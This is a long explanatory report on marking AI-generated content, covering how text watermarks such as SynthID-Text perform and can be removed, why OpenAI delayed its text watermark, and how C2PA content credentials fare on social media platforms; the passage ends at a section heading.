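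Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a crude measure, and Google published only totals, which nobody outside the company can check. The researchers also had people compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions, generated by Google's open-weight model Gemma 7B, and published the data. The raters had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark slowed generation by only 0.57%.

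Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) independently tested SynthID-Text in *Watermarks Without Verification*. They ran its public version, in the non-distortionary configuration, on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended prompts three times: with the watermark, without it from the same random seed, and without it from a different seed. The third set shows how much a model's answers ordinarily differ between runs. The models also attempted 364 programming problems under the same three conditions, with ten attempts at each.

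Before the runs, the researchers set the largest differences they would ignore. On prose, both models stayed within every limit. Perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, changed by 0.3%, against a limit of 5%. Another language model, judging blind, rated most pairs a tie. The overall win rate of the watermarked answers was 50.1% for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama, where 50% means no preference. On these measures, the watermark changed the text no more than a new random seed did.

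The results for code were slightly less reassuring. With Gemma, 61.8% of watermarked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of unwatermarked ones. With Llama, the rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%. That loss was statistically significant, and its margin of error extended just beyond the five-point limit, so the study does not show that the watermark is harmless for Llama's code. Still, a loss of about three points is much smaller than many programmers feared.

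Their fear has some basis. According to Nemecek and colleagues, a green-list watermark on every token does make code fail more often. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) proposes marking only the tokens where entropy is above a threshold and having the detector count only those. This recovers most of the lost correctness. The worry about code therefore applies mainly to schemes that change the word distribution.

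### How often do detectors find the mark?

Detection was a bigger problem than quality in the same study. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in 39% of 200-token prose passages from each model. At 400 tokens, it found the watermark in 59% of Gemma's passages and 56% of Llama's.

The watermark was barely detectable in code. The detector scored a marked code sample higher than an unmarked one 55% of the time for Gemma and 57% for Llama, where guessing would get 50%. On full-length prose, the figures were 78% and 82%. In a line such as `for (i=0; i<n; i++)`, the model has almost nothing to choose after the first few characters. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could separate them. The samples were also short, with fewer than 1% of Gemma's reaching 200 tokens.

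Puccetti's study, one of the European Commission's *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026), is much more optimistic. He rates watermarking's performance as "very high" and only "mildly" dependent on text length. At the same false-positive rate, the six schemes in his illustrative tests detected 96% to 100% of 200-token passages and 83% to 96% of 50-token passages. One of his two test models was a version of Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of model family can't explain the gap.

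Puccetti's choice of schemes and model probably explains this. All six schemes he tested favour some tokens over others, as the green list does, and SynthID-Text was not among them. A scheme that may shift probabilities can force a signal into the text, while a non-distortionary one can use only the randomness already there. Puccetti also used the base version of Llama, whereas Nemecek and colleagues used the version trained to follow instructions. Dathathri and colleagues point out that training on human feedback can reduce entropy, and that larger or more advanced models tend to have less of it. If so, watermarks could become harder to detect as models improve.

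The 39% figure is probably too low for the best available detector. Nemecek and colleagues used the plain average of the scores, though Google's public release also includes a trained detector. OpenAI's figure for its own 2026 watermark, about 80% at the same length and false-positive rate, also suggests that a higher rate is possible. But the figures for green-list schemes are a poor guide to products whose developers promise not to alter word probabilities, and Puccetti's rating on length looks too generous for such products.

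Even a weak watermark detector's flags are more likely to be right than those of OpenAI's withdrawn classifier. If all 200 AI essays in the earlier class of 1,000 came from a watermarked model and were only 200 tokens long, a detector that catches 39% of them would flag 78, along with 8 of the human essays. That makes 91% of its flags right, compared with 42% for the classifier. It would still miss 122 AI essays, so a teacher could put some weight on a match but should conclude almost nothing from the lack of one.

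Evidence conflicts on whether text watermarks work equally well across languages. Dathathri and colleagues report that SynthID-Text performs consistently across languages, but Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in 11 languages that found uneven quality and detectability. No company has published figures by language for a watermark in use.

### What happens when someone edits the text?

Light editing usually leaves enough of the mark to detect. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that if every token in a 1,000-token text were green, even the most damaging possible changes to 200 of them would leave *z* at about 6.3. In Puccetti's tests, which replaced half the words in each passage with synonyms, detection ranged from 48% to 99.5%, depending on the scheme and the model. For the original green-list scheme, it was 75.5% on one model and 86% on the other. The most durable scheme, Unigram,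 uses one fixed green list for every step, which makes the list easier for outsiders to work out.

Not every product holds up this well. Rijo's report on OpenAI's 2026 watermark gave a detection rate of only 17% after a quarter of the words were changed.

A full rewrite damages the watermark much more. Nemecek and colleagues conclude from earlier research that paraphrasing by another model greatly weakens the signal and that the mark does not survive translation. Developers largely agree. Aaronson said in his 2022 lecture that his scheme could not detect paraphrased output, and Anthropic says that replacing every word will remove the mark. Text length matters here too. Puccetti reports that Kirchenbauer and colleagues later found that paraphrases often keep stretches of the original long enough to carry some signal. A watermark is therefore "removed" when the remaining evidence is too weak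 to detect at a given text length and threshold.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark without knowing the key and without a serious loss of quality. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge the quality of a text and can make changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving it. It also assumes that a series of such changes can eventually turn any good answer into any other.

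The theorem covers images as well as text, but it applies only if real attackers meet its assumptions. Harel-Canada and colleagues restated those assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) and tested the attack. According to Puccetti, they found that watermarks can resist it in practice. The theorem rules out a watermark that nobody could remove, but a mark that survives ordinary copying and light editing would still help find text whose origin nobody tried to hide.

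### What does a match prove?

A match shows that the watermarked model probably chose many of the words, but not whose ideas they express. If someone writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English version carries Claude's watermark throughout, because Claude chose every English word. If Claude only corrects the grammar of an English essay, there may be too few new words for a detector to notice. Judging people strictly by the result could therefore penalise those who need more help with the language than those who need only small corrections. Published error rates are of little use in such cases, since they usually come from comparing fully marked text with unmarked text.

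A robust mark also makes misattribution easier. Someone can greatly change the meaning of a passage by editing a few words, and the detector will still link it to the developer. Researchers have also shown that outsiders can learn to imitate some watermarks if they see enough marked text. Puccetti considers this tension inherent because a mark that survives edits will survive malicious ones too. Signed metadata is much harder to forge, but it disappears when someone copies and pastes the text.

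Because the key is secret, the public for now mostly depends on developers to run the detector and report the result honestly. Aaronson explained that a developer could publish the key so that anyone could run a detector, but that this would also help people evade or forge the watermark. In 2023 he did not know how to build a text watermark that anyone could check but only the developer could apply. Such schemes now exist, though Puccetti finds them less robust than those with a secret key.

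The same secrecy makes it hard to confirm that a watermark does not identify users. The published version of SynthID-Text does not encode who made a request. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key, then trace a text to a customer by checking which key matches its watermark. The text would look the same either way, so only an audit of the company's keys could show whether it was doing this.

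## Why did OpenAI leave its text watermark unreleased?

OpenAI had a working prototype of a text watermark before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The watermark was reportedly ready to release by the summer of 2023, but ChatGPT's users did not get one until October 2026. OpenAI attributed the delay to technical problems and concerns about fairness. According to leaked documents and the researcher who designed the watermark, OpenAI also delayed because it feared losing customers.

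### From prototype to leak

In his November 2022 lecture, Aaronson said he hoped OpenAI would roll the watermark out "with future GPT releases". By May 2026, OpenAI still had not released it.

A year after the lecture, most of the obstacles Aaronson described were not technical. In The Texas Orator's *An Interview with Dr. Scott Aaronson* (2024), conducted around November 2023, he worried that customers would ask "Why is big brother watching me?" and switch to another model. He wondered whether all the AI companies could agree to act together, and didn't know who should have access to the detector. President Biden had just spoken in favour of watermarking, but Aaronson noticed that the fine print mostly concerned audio and visual content, which "became a sticking point". A few months later, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, he still expected a release, and said that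 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all wanted to move towards one "slowly and cautiously".

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI staff had debated the watermark for about two years and that it had been ready for about one. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person said. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) reproduces parts of the article, which relied on internal documents and people familiar with the matter.

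According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), staff had last discussed the watermark in early June and decided to evaluate less controversial alternatives. They also wanted a plan by autumn to influence public opinion and legislation, because without one the company would risk its "credibility as responsible actors". Digital Watch's *OpenAI delays release of anti-cheating tool* reports that some employees disagreed with the delay, arguing that the benefits outweighed the risks because students could now produce an essay in seconds.

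### What "99.9% effective" meant

The internal documents described the watermarks as "99.9% effective when enough new text is created by ChatGPT". The published wording does not specify how much text is enough, or whether the text had been edited. "Effective" could mean that the detector found 99.9% of marked passages, or that it wrongly flagged only one unmarked passage in 1,000. Aaronson later said that a detector could attribute a document to ChatGPT "with >99.9% confidence", which fits the second reading better.

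Justin Fisher, commenting on Daily Nous, objected that "enough" could mean many books' worth of text. That seems too pessimistic, because the 2022 prototype gave a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens. But he was right that the figure is little help to a teacher judging an essay-length text that a student has lightly edited. OpenAI's 2026 watermark, which was detected in about 80% of unedited 200-token passages, is a better guide to what a text watermark can do on short texts.

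### The two surveys

Willison (2024), in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, quotes the Journal's description of both surveys, which OpenAI ran in April 2023. In the first, which OpenAI commissioned, people worldwide "supported the idea of an AI detection tool" by four to one. This is good evidence that the public liked the idea, but the question as reported was not specifically about watermarks, or about what respondents would give up to have them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* reported the result as 80% support, which would be correct only if nobody was undecided.

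In the second survey, of ChatGPT users, 69% believed that "cheating detection technology" would lead to false accusations of using AI. They had good reason for this, because OpenAI's own classifier was still online and had a false-positive rate of 9%. However, a watermark detector produces far fewer false positives if the developer sets a strict threshold, so respondents may have been drawing on experience with a different kind of tool.

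The result that received the most attention was that nearly 30% of respondents "would use ChatGPT less if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't". Tom's Hardware reported that 30% would "likely switch to a rival", a much stronger claim. The respondents did not say how much less they would use ChatGPT. If 30% of users, each with average use, cut back by a tenth, total use would fall by 3%. If they cut back by half, it would fall by 15%.

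The survey also measured what people said they would do, and their actual behaviour could differ in either direction. A watermark is invisible, so many users might forget about it. But a few news stories about students caught by a watermark could drive away people who had not minded it when surveyed.

The end of the survey question matters most for policy because it specified that ChatGPT would mark its text and a rival would not. No published figure shows how many users would have cut back if every major chatbot had marked its text, so the survey results can't separate dislike of watermarks from the ease of switching.

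### OpenAI's published reasons

OpenAI responded to the Journal's story on 4 August 2024 by updating its May post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The company confirmed that it had a text watermark and was still considering it. It said it had put audio and visual content first because the risks there were widely seen as higher. This is a sensible way to order research but a less convincing reason to hold back a tool that was reportedly finished.

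OpenAI concluded that evading the watermark was "trivial" for bad actors. It reported that the watermark survived localised changes but not translation or rewording by another model. Users could also evade it by asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. This works because the watermark depends on runs of neighbouring tokens, and deleting the characters creates runs that the software never scored.

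This is accurate, but OpenAI had known most of it from the start. Aaronson conceded in his 2022 lecture that paraphrasing would defeat the watermark. In an April 2023 interview with AXRP, he described how a student could request a term paper in French and put it through Google Translate. OpenAI kept working on the watermark anyway, so the weakness alone doesn't explain why it still hadn't released it a year later.

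How much the weakness matters also depends on who is hiding the text's origin. A propaganda operation would certainly take the extra step, but many students would not. "I know most academic cheaters are pretty low effort, otherwise they'd do the work," Aaronson said in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025). Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* says it is realistic to make evasion hard enough that most AI-generated content can be identified, but expects watermarks to be of limited use in high-stakes settings. Barak's talk *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking* (2023) covered the proof that determined attackers can remove any watermark under certain assumptions, yet even he thought weaker ones could still be useful.

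Earlier in 2024, OpenAI had begun attaching content credentials to DALL-E 3 images, even though they had the same weakness. In its May post, OpenAI acknowledged that people could remove the credentials but argued that they were still worth having because they were hard to fake. A text watermark is easier to forge than a signed credential, so the cases differ, but ease of removal was evidently not enough to stop OpenAI from releasing the image credentials.

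**Non-native speakers.** OpenAI also feared that a watermark could stigmatize AI as a writing aid for people whose first language is not English. A watermark detector would mostly flag these writers correctly, because ChatGPT had chosen their words. The harm would come from teachers or employers who treat help with English as cheating. Liang and colleagues found a different problem in 2023, when classifiers wrongly flagged essays that non-native speakers had written themselves.

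*ChainMark* (2026), which proposes its own watermark, also warns that stronger watermarks expose people who relied on their AI use being undetectable. It lists second-language writers, students under inequitable AI policies and whistleblowers who reword sensitive material. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's post quantifies this harm.

The concern is a good reason to be careful about who uses a detector and for what, but a weaker reason to withhold the watermark, because teachers kept checking essays without it. Many used classifiers instead, which in 2023 put non-native writers at risk of being wrongly flagged even if they had never used ChatGPT.

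OpenAI's third point was that even a low false-positive rate produces many false positives if enough people use the detector. Turnitin's customers ran 65 million essays through its AI detector in three months of 2023. If humans had written all of them, a detector with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would have wrongly flagged 65,000.

A developer can reduce the number of false flags by choosing a stricter threshold. At the threshold Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested for their green-list scheme, which has a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, the same essays would produce around 1,950 false flags. At a rate of one in a million, they would produce 65. Stricter thresholds need longer texts. That seems reasonable for essays of a thousand words or more, but the detector may miss most watermarks in short answers and emails. OpenAI's objection is therefore strong against a detector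 used on any paragraph, but not against one used only on longer texts.

OpenAI said it was also in the early stages of researching cryptographically signed metadata for text, which it found promising because signatures produce no false positives. But metadata is easier to circumvent than a watermark, since it disappears when someone copies the text into another document. It would also not remove the stigma for non-native speakers, because a signature confirming that ChatGPT wrote a cover letter is at least as damaging as a watermark suggesting it.

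### Google released a watermark under the same conditions

None of OpenAI's technical objections made a release impossible, since Google faced the same problems and still watermarked Gemini's text in 2024. Translation defeats Google's watermark too, and Gemini also has users who are not native English speakers. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes Google's description of the release as, to its knowledge, the first large-scale deployment of a text watermark, "serving millions of users".

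But Google avoided the hardest part, giving other people a detector. When the Journal wrote about OpenAI, Google's detection tool was in beta testing and not widely available. More than a year later, Aaronson complained that Google had been "stingy with granting access", so the mark was of little use to colleagues who wanted to check their students' work. Limiting access to a detector reduces the number of false accusations and gives customers less reason to leave.

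OpenAI had not settled who should be able to use the detector. If anyone could, a cheater could keep editing an essay until it passed, but restricting access meant deciding whom to trust. Its staff discussed offering the detector directly to educators, or to companies that help schools find plagiarism, according to The Decoder. Aaronson told Axios that the simplest option was a public web page where people could paste in text, but that OpenAI had been "leery" of this from the start. The difficulty over access was probably one of the better reasons for delay, though the August 2024 update does not mention it.

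Google's experience is less informative about whether customers would leave if they knew a chatbot's text was watermarked. In its test on live Gemini traffic, users could not tell which answers carried the watermark, so their ratings showed only whether it made the text worse. Google also had less to lose than OpenAI if some people used its chatbot less, because it earns most of its money from advertising.

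### Why neither of two firms would mark first

Aaronson told Axios that every company is "leery of doing this unilaterally" because each worries that some customers will leave for a competitor. A simple model with invented numbers helps show what could change this reluctance.

Suppose two AI companies each earn 100 while neither watermarks its text. If only one starts watermarking, some of its customers switch to its rival, so it earns 90 and the rival earns 110. This 10% loss would match OpenAI's survey if the 30% of users who said they would use ChatGPT less cut their use by a third, and revenue fell in proportion.

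If both firms mark their text, customers can no longer escape the watermark by switching. If only the public benefits, each firm bears a small cost and earns 99, because the teachers and readers who learn more about where text came from don't pay the AI companies for it. If marking makes customers trust both products more and buy more of them, each firm earns 104.

| What one firm earns | Rival does not mark | Rival marks, only the public benefits | Rival marks, both firms gain from trust |
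|---|---|---|---|
| Firm does not mark | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Firm marks | 90 | 99 | 104 |

A firm earns more by not watermarking its text, whatever its rival does. If the rival doesn't watermark, the firm earns 100 without a watermark and 90 with one. If the rival does, the firm earns 110 without a watermark and 99 or 104 with one. Both firms therefore leave their text unmarked and earn 100 each.

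When both firms would gain from greater trust, they face a prisoner's dilemma. They would prefer to earn 104 each, but neither can achieve that alone, and once both have promised to mark, each can gain 6 by breaking the promise. A voluntary pledge without a penalty would not solve this problem, but an enforceable agreement with a penalty of more than 6 would.

When only the public benefits from marking, the firms have no reason to agree to it. Suppose marking leaves each of two firms with 99 instead of 100 and gives the public a benefit worth 20. Everyone together would be 18 better off, but the firms would still refuse because each would lose 1. So a rule requiring marking has to come from outside, for example from a government.

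It is hard to tell which case is closer to the truth. The four-to-one survey suggests that the public would benefit from a watermark, but not that OpenAI would earn anything by releasing one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) is fairly hopeful about business customers, and expects AI providers to eventually give them what they want, even if watermarks produce evidence that a service is underperforming. It is more pessimistic about companies such as Meta and TikTok, which offer AI tools in their own social media apps and have little reason to produce evidence that those tools were used.

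Some customers would also value a marked product less even if every competitor marked too. A commenter on Daily Nous pointed out that these include students who cheat and professionals whose readers would reject a good report if they knew it was made with AI. If there are many such customers, each firm might earn well below 99 when both mark, and would resist an agreement even more strongly.

The model leaves out reputation. Another commenter on the same page expected Google and Anthropic to follow if OpenAI marked its text, because otherwise they would look irresponsible. In the case where only the public benefits, a firm would match a rival that had already marked if not doing so meant a reputational loss of more than 11. Google went first and OpenAI did not follow for two years, so the pressure was evidently weaker than that. Google's decision to mark alone also suggests that the first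 firm to mark can lose less than 10, at least while hardly anyone can use the detector.

### How much did each reason count?

There is good evidence that OpenAI worried about losing customers. The company asked its users about this risk, and the Journal found that employees had wavered between transparency and their desire to attract and retain users. Aaronson had raised the same worry in The Texas Orator months before the leak, so he was not repeating the press. OpenAI did not include this worry in its published list of reasons. Its spokesperson came closest by mentioning the watermark's "likely impact on the broader ecosystem beyond OpenAI", as TechSpot reported, but that phrase is too vague to tell whether it covers losing customers.

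TechSpot considers the 30% figure the likely main reason for the delay. Willison argues more carefully that determined cheaters can choose a model without a watermark, so a company that is alone in marking its text puts itself at a competitive disadvantage for something that doesn't work. On this view, the commercial and technical reasons are hard to separate, because customers and cheaters can both switch to an unmarked rival. *Position* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) similarly lists competitive risk as a barrier to text watermarks, alongside robustness, attribution and control of the detection tool.

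The evidence does not support dismissing OpenAI's other reasons as excuses. False accusations were a real risk, and so was unfair treatment of second-language writers, which Aaronson had worried about since at least 2023. But the right response to those risks was to set strict thresholds and limit how people used the detector, and OpenAI could have tried both in a small release to researchers or schools. Circumvention is the weakest of the published reasons, because OpenAI knew about the problem early and had accepted it for images.

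Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each reason contributed. The full documents are not public, different employees probably weighed the risks differently, and Aaronson himself says that OpenAI worried about customers "among other things". The eventual release does not show which reason mattered most either. OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in October 2026 "to comply with the EU AI Act", and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that new Claude models launched in the EU since August carry marks from the first day. Because the law also bound OpenAI's competitors, it reduced the commercial risk of marking, but it would have required a watermark whichever reason had held OpenAI back.

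## Why do content credentials often fail to reach viewers?

OpenAI feared being the only company to watermark its text, but it began attaching content credentials to images in early 2024 without waiting for its rivals. To get those credentials to viewers, however, a developer depends on social media platforms. Credentials sit in a file's metadata, which few people ever open. Most people see the picture in a social feed, where the platform decides whether to keep the credential, read it and show a label.

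### What a credential contains

The technical name for a content credential is a *C2PA manifest*. C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, describes how software or a camera builds one. Suppose someone asks an AI image generator for a photorealistic picture of a flooded street.

The generator first writes several *assertions*, or statements about the file. Assertions come in 20 standard kinds, and every manifest must include two of them, according to an explainer by C2PA (2025). One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". The other, a *hard binding*, ties the manifest to this particular file through a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's bytes. Changing even one byte changes the hash. Optional assertions can record the picture's *ingredients*, such as an older photo or the user's prompt.

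The software then lists the assertions in a *claim* and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key can produce it. The key's owner is identified by a certificate from a certificate authority, as with secure websites, and C2PA publishes a *trust list* of the authorities that meet its requirements. Because certificates expire, the signer can add a trusted time-stamp to show that the manifest existed while the certificate was valid.

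A validator, the program that checks credentials, recalculates the file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It also checks the signature and traces the certificate back to an authority on the trust list. If every check passes, the viewer learns who signed the statements and that nobody has since changed them or the bytes the hash covers. For the flood picture, the credential might prove that OpenAI signed a statement that its software created the image.

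A content credential does not prove that a signed statement is true. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. A news site could sign a real photo of last year's flood and present it as today's, and the credential would still be valid.

The hash may also cover less than the whole file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises C2PA for letting software exclude some bytes, and since May 2025 the specification has allowed it to exclude a file's ordinary metadata. Someone could then change the date in that metadata without invalidating the credential. This matters more for press photos than for AI images whose signed manifest records their origin.

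A missing credential, like a missing watermark, does not show whether an image is AI-generated, because photos from older cameras have no credentials and AI images may have lost theirs.

### From the generator to the feed

The flood picture can lose its credential before it reaches a social network. In a quick test, The Decoder found that videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept the credential when saved with the download button but lost it when saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as". Mantzarlis (2025) reports in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere was enough to remove its metadata, as was cropping.

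Editing can also remove or invalidate a credential. Software that supports C2PA can write a new manifest that names the earlier version of the picture as its parent, but other software may discard the old manifest or leave it in a file that no longer matches the manifest's hash. OpenAI lists format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that break or remove metadata. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen into a new file, so the new file lacks the credential.

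Next, the platform processes the upload. Social networks often change a picture's resolution or compression. Viewers may not notice the difference, but the file's bytes change, and so does its hash. If the platform copied the old manifest into the new file, the credential would fail validation. To keep the record intact, the platform has to write and sign a new manifest that declares the change. A platform can therefore destroy credentials unintentionally if its engineers have not built a way to preserve them.

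Even a platform that discards the credential can read it first and label the post. Nine platforms, including Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, say in their policies that they look for embedded signals such as credentials, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), but they do not all look for the same ones. Meta AI marks its images with a plain metadata tag from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. According to IPTC, in March 2026 Instagram seemed to read this tag but not C2PA manifests, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but recognised only OpenAI's manifests and not Google's more complex ones.

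IPTC recommends that AI companies use both the tag and a manifest. This would probably get more images labelled, but anyone can edit the tag because it is unsigned. Young and colleagues worry that platforms that treat unsigned metadata like a secure credential will show viewers manipulated information.

Finally, a platform may read the credential but not show it to viewers. Andy Parsons, an Adobe executive who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

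### What happened when people tested the platforms

Washington Post reporters generated a video with Sora for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), confirmed that the video had a credential issued by OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms using the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and viewers had to click on the description to find the words "Altered or synthetic content".

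One clip can't show how often platforms label AI videos, or that all eight platforms broke a promise. TikTok and LinkedIn said in 2024 that they would use credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest promised this only for images, and Snapchat had no apparent ties to the standard. A Google spokesperson told the Post that "adoption will take time". LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record, and Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond.

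Indicator ran a much larger audit in October 2025. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own AI tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

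Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings. They gave Indicator background information and described labelling as a work in progress that would improve. Google and LinkedIn did not respond.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than before. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the most, at 67% each. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest missed Google's content. Whether a file was labelled also depended on the device used to upload it.

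Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran the most recent upload test on 21 September 2026 and reported it in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). They used ten AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, posted them from empty accounts, and checked for labels 24 hours later. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026: three developers' tools | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026: ten tools |
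|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Missing signals explain little of the shortfall in September. Only the two files from Luma, a video and image generator, lacked machine-readable signals. Excluding those files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%.

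The two tests used different tools, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But Instagram almost certainly improved, because it labelled all five September uploads from Meta, Google and OpenAI after mostly missing those developers' images in March. The evidence on YouTube is mixed. It labelled everything from OpenAI in March but missed the one OpenAI video that the researchers uploaded in September. OpenAI may have changed its files, YouTube may have changed its software, or the result may just reflect the small sample.

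A label may also be hard to notice. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram and YouTube put some kinds of label only in a post's description, one or two clicks away, while TikTok and X showed all their labels directly.

Upload tests mostly use files that carry a signal, but many fakes in circulation may never have had one. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts in late August, mostly on subjects such as war, floods and elections, and examined 500 of them by hand. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts on these subjects that the researchers judged to be deepfakes. The median number of views was 160,000. The researchers identified deepfakes by eye and counted only clear cases, so they may have missed the most convincing ones. Still, the result suggests that platforms label less often in ordinary use than in tests with marked files.

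Some platforms have since put more responsibility on their users. On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI images and videos that their posters had not labelled (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). It admitted that its systems may make mistakes and said creators could request a review. Facebook is also limiting the reach of unlabelled AI content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). These penalties may persuade careless users to add a label, but Instagram still has to detect an unlabelled post before it can penalise anyone. In August, X had no general rule requiring users to label AI content, and in November it was testing a new automated way to detect and tag such posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*).

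### Why developers now add a watermark

Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts where they could, to see which signals had survived. The platforms had stripped most of the signals. The main exceptions were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers could still detect, which is consistent with the metadata being lost and the watermark remaining.

The main reason to pair credentials with watermarks is that credentials can be lost. If the flood picture loses its credential, a detector may still find the watermark and link the picture to OpenAI. But the viewer may not be able to learn from the watermark alone when the picture was made or how it was edited.

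Linking the two more closely can recover those details. In what C2PA calls a *durable content credential*, the watermark contains an identifier, and an online repository stores a copy of the manifest. If a picture arrives without its credential, a validator can read the identifier from the pixels and look up the manifest. Young and colleagues recommend this combination because the watermark helps the record survive a platform's processing and the signature makes the record hard to forge.

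If the watermark is gone too, software can search the repository with a *fingerprint*, a code calculated from the picture that stays roughly the same after small changes. Fingerprints can match similar but different pictures, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results.

Developers who use watermarks still depend on platforms to run the right detector and display the result. In the September test, TikTok failed to label three files that had both a credential and a SynthID watermark, two from OpenAI and one from the video company Runway. TikTok names only C2PA metadata and its own AI effects as detection methods, so it may not have looked for the watermark, but that would not explain why it missed the credentials.

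Developers can bypass the platforms by giving the public a detector, as OpenAI and Google now do. A public detector makes a watermark easier to evade, so Young and colleagues advise companies to take precautions first, such as using several watermarks or different keys. The detector also helps only people suspicious enough to upload a picture, and someone scrolling past the flood picture would probably never check it.

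### What does a developer gain by signing?

The White House pledge covered the marks on a company's own content, but not whether other companies' platforms would show them. A developer can therefore fully keep its promise even if viewers never see the marks.

OpenAI's files in the September test came close to this. Its image and video both had ordinary metadata, a valid credential and a watermark. Instagram and X labelled both files, but TikTok labelled neither. YouTube, where the researchers tested only videos, did not label OpenAI's. Google's Gemini files had similar signals and a visible mark, and the platforms labelled all seven uploads. Two files per developer are too few to rank OpenAI against Google, but OpenAI's results show that thorough marking does not guarantee a label.

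This reduces what developers gain from marking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that signing its images costs a developer 2 a year and would earn it public trust worth 10 if every platform showed a label. If the gain is proportional to the share of uploads shown with a label, the developer breaks even at 20%. At the Post's rate of one platform in eight, it would gain 1.25, less than the cost. At the 61% that Rijsbosch and colleagues measured, it would gain 6.1.

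Platforms have a similar problem, since software for reading credentials is more useful when more files have them. Developers and platforms make each other's work on credentials more useful, whereas with text watermarks a firm could win customers by leaving its rival to mark alone. Both could therefore settle into doing a lot or very little, and a joint standard such as C2PA should help them do more. But showing labels may also hurt platforms, because people engaged less with content labelled as AI-generated in studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

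Developers without a social network can reasonably blame their dependence on others, but this is a poor excuse for Google and Meta, which each run both AI generators and large platforms. Both regularly failed to label content from their own tools in Indicator's first audit. They also sit on C2PA's steering committee, so helping to run the standard evidently does not ensure that a company's own products follow it well. *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (Southern, 2026) reported that TikTok had joined the committee too, two months before TikTok missed OpenAI's files.

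OpenAI has not given up on credentials either, despite their limited benefit. It kept signing images after the Post's test, and in May 2026 it had its product certified as conforming to C2PA so that platforms could read its credentials more reliably. It may have expected platforms to get better at displaying credentials, or been preparing for laws that would require marking anyway. The evidence suggests that poor display by platforms makes marking less useful and gives developers less reason to invest in it, but has not led to a withdrawal like that of OpenAI's text classifier.

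Regulators have mostly focused on the companies that make AI generators, as Mantzarlis noted in 2025, but California is about to regulate platforms too. From January 2027, its AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, keep it where technically feasible, and tell users when it reliably indicates that AI generated or substantially altered the content. Young and colleagues described these duties in January 2026, while the legislature was still amending the law, and warned that the wording could also cover unsigned metadata. If it does, platforms could comply by showing users information that anyone could have edited.

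## How far do developers mark images, audio and video?

A platform can read a mark only if the AI tool has put one in the file. Researchers have checked whether tools do this by testing files and by reading what companies publish. In 2025, fewer than two in five image generators marked their output, yet most companies that had signed the White House pledge earned full points for provenance. Both findings are believable because large developers mark their output far more often than the many smaller apps built on other companies' models.

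### A test of 50 image generators

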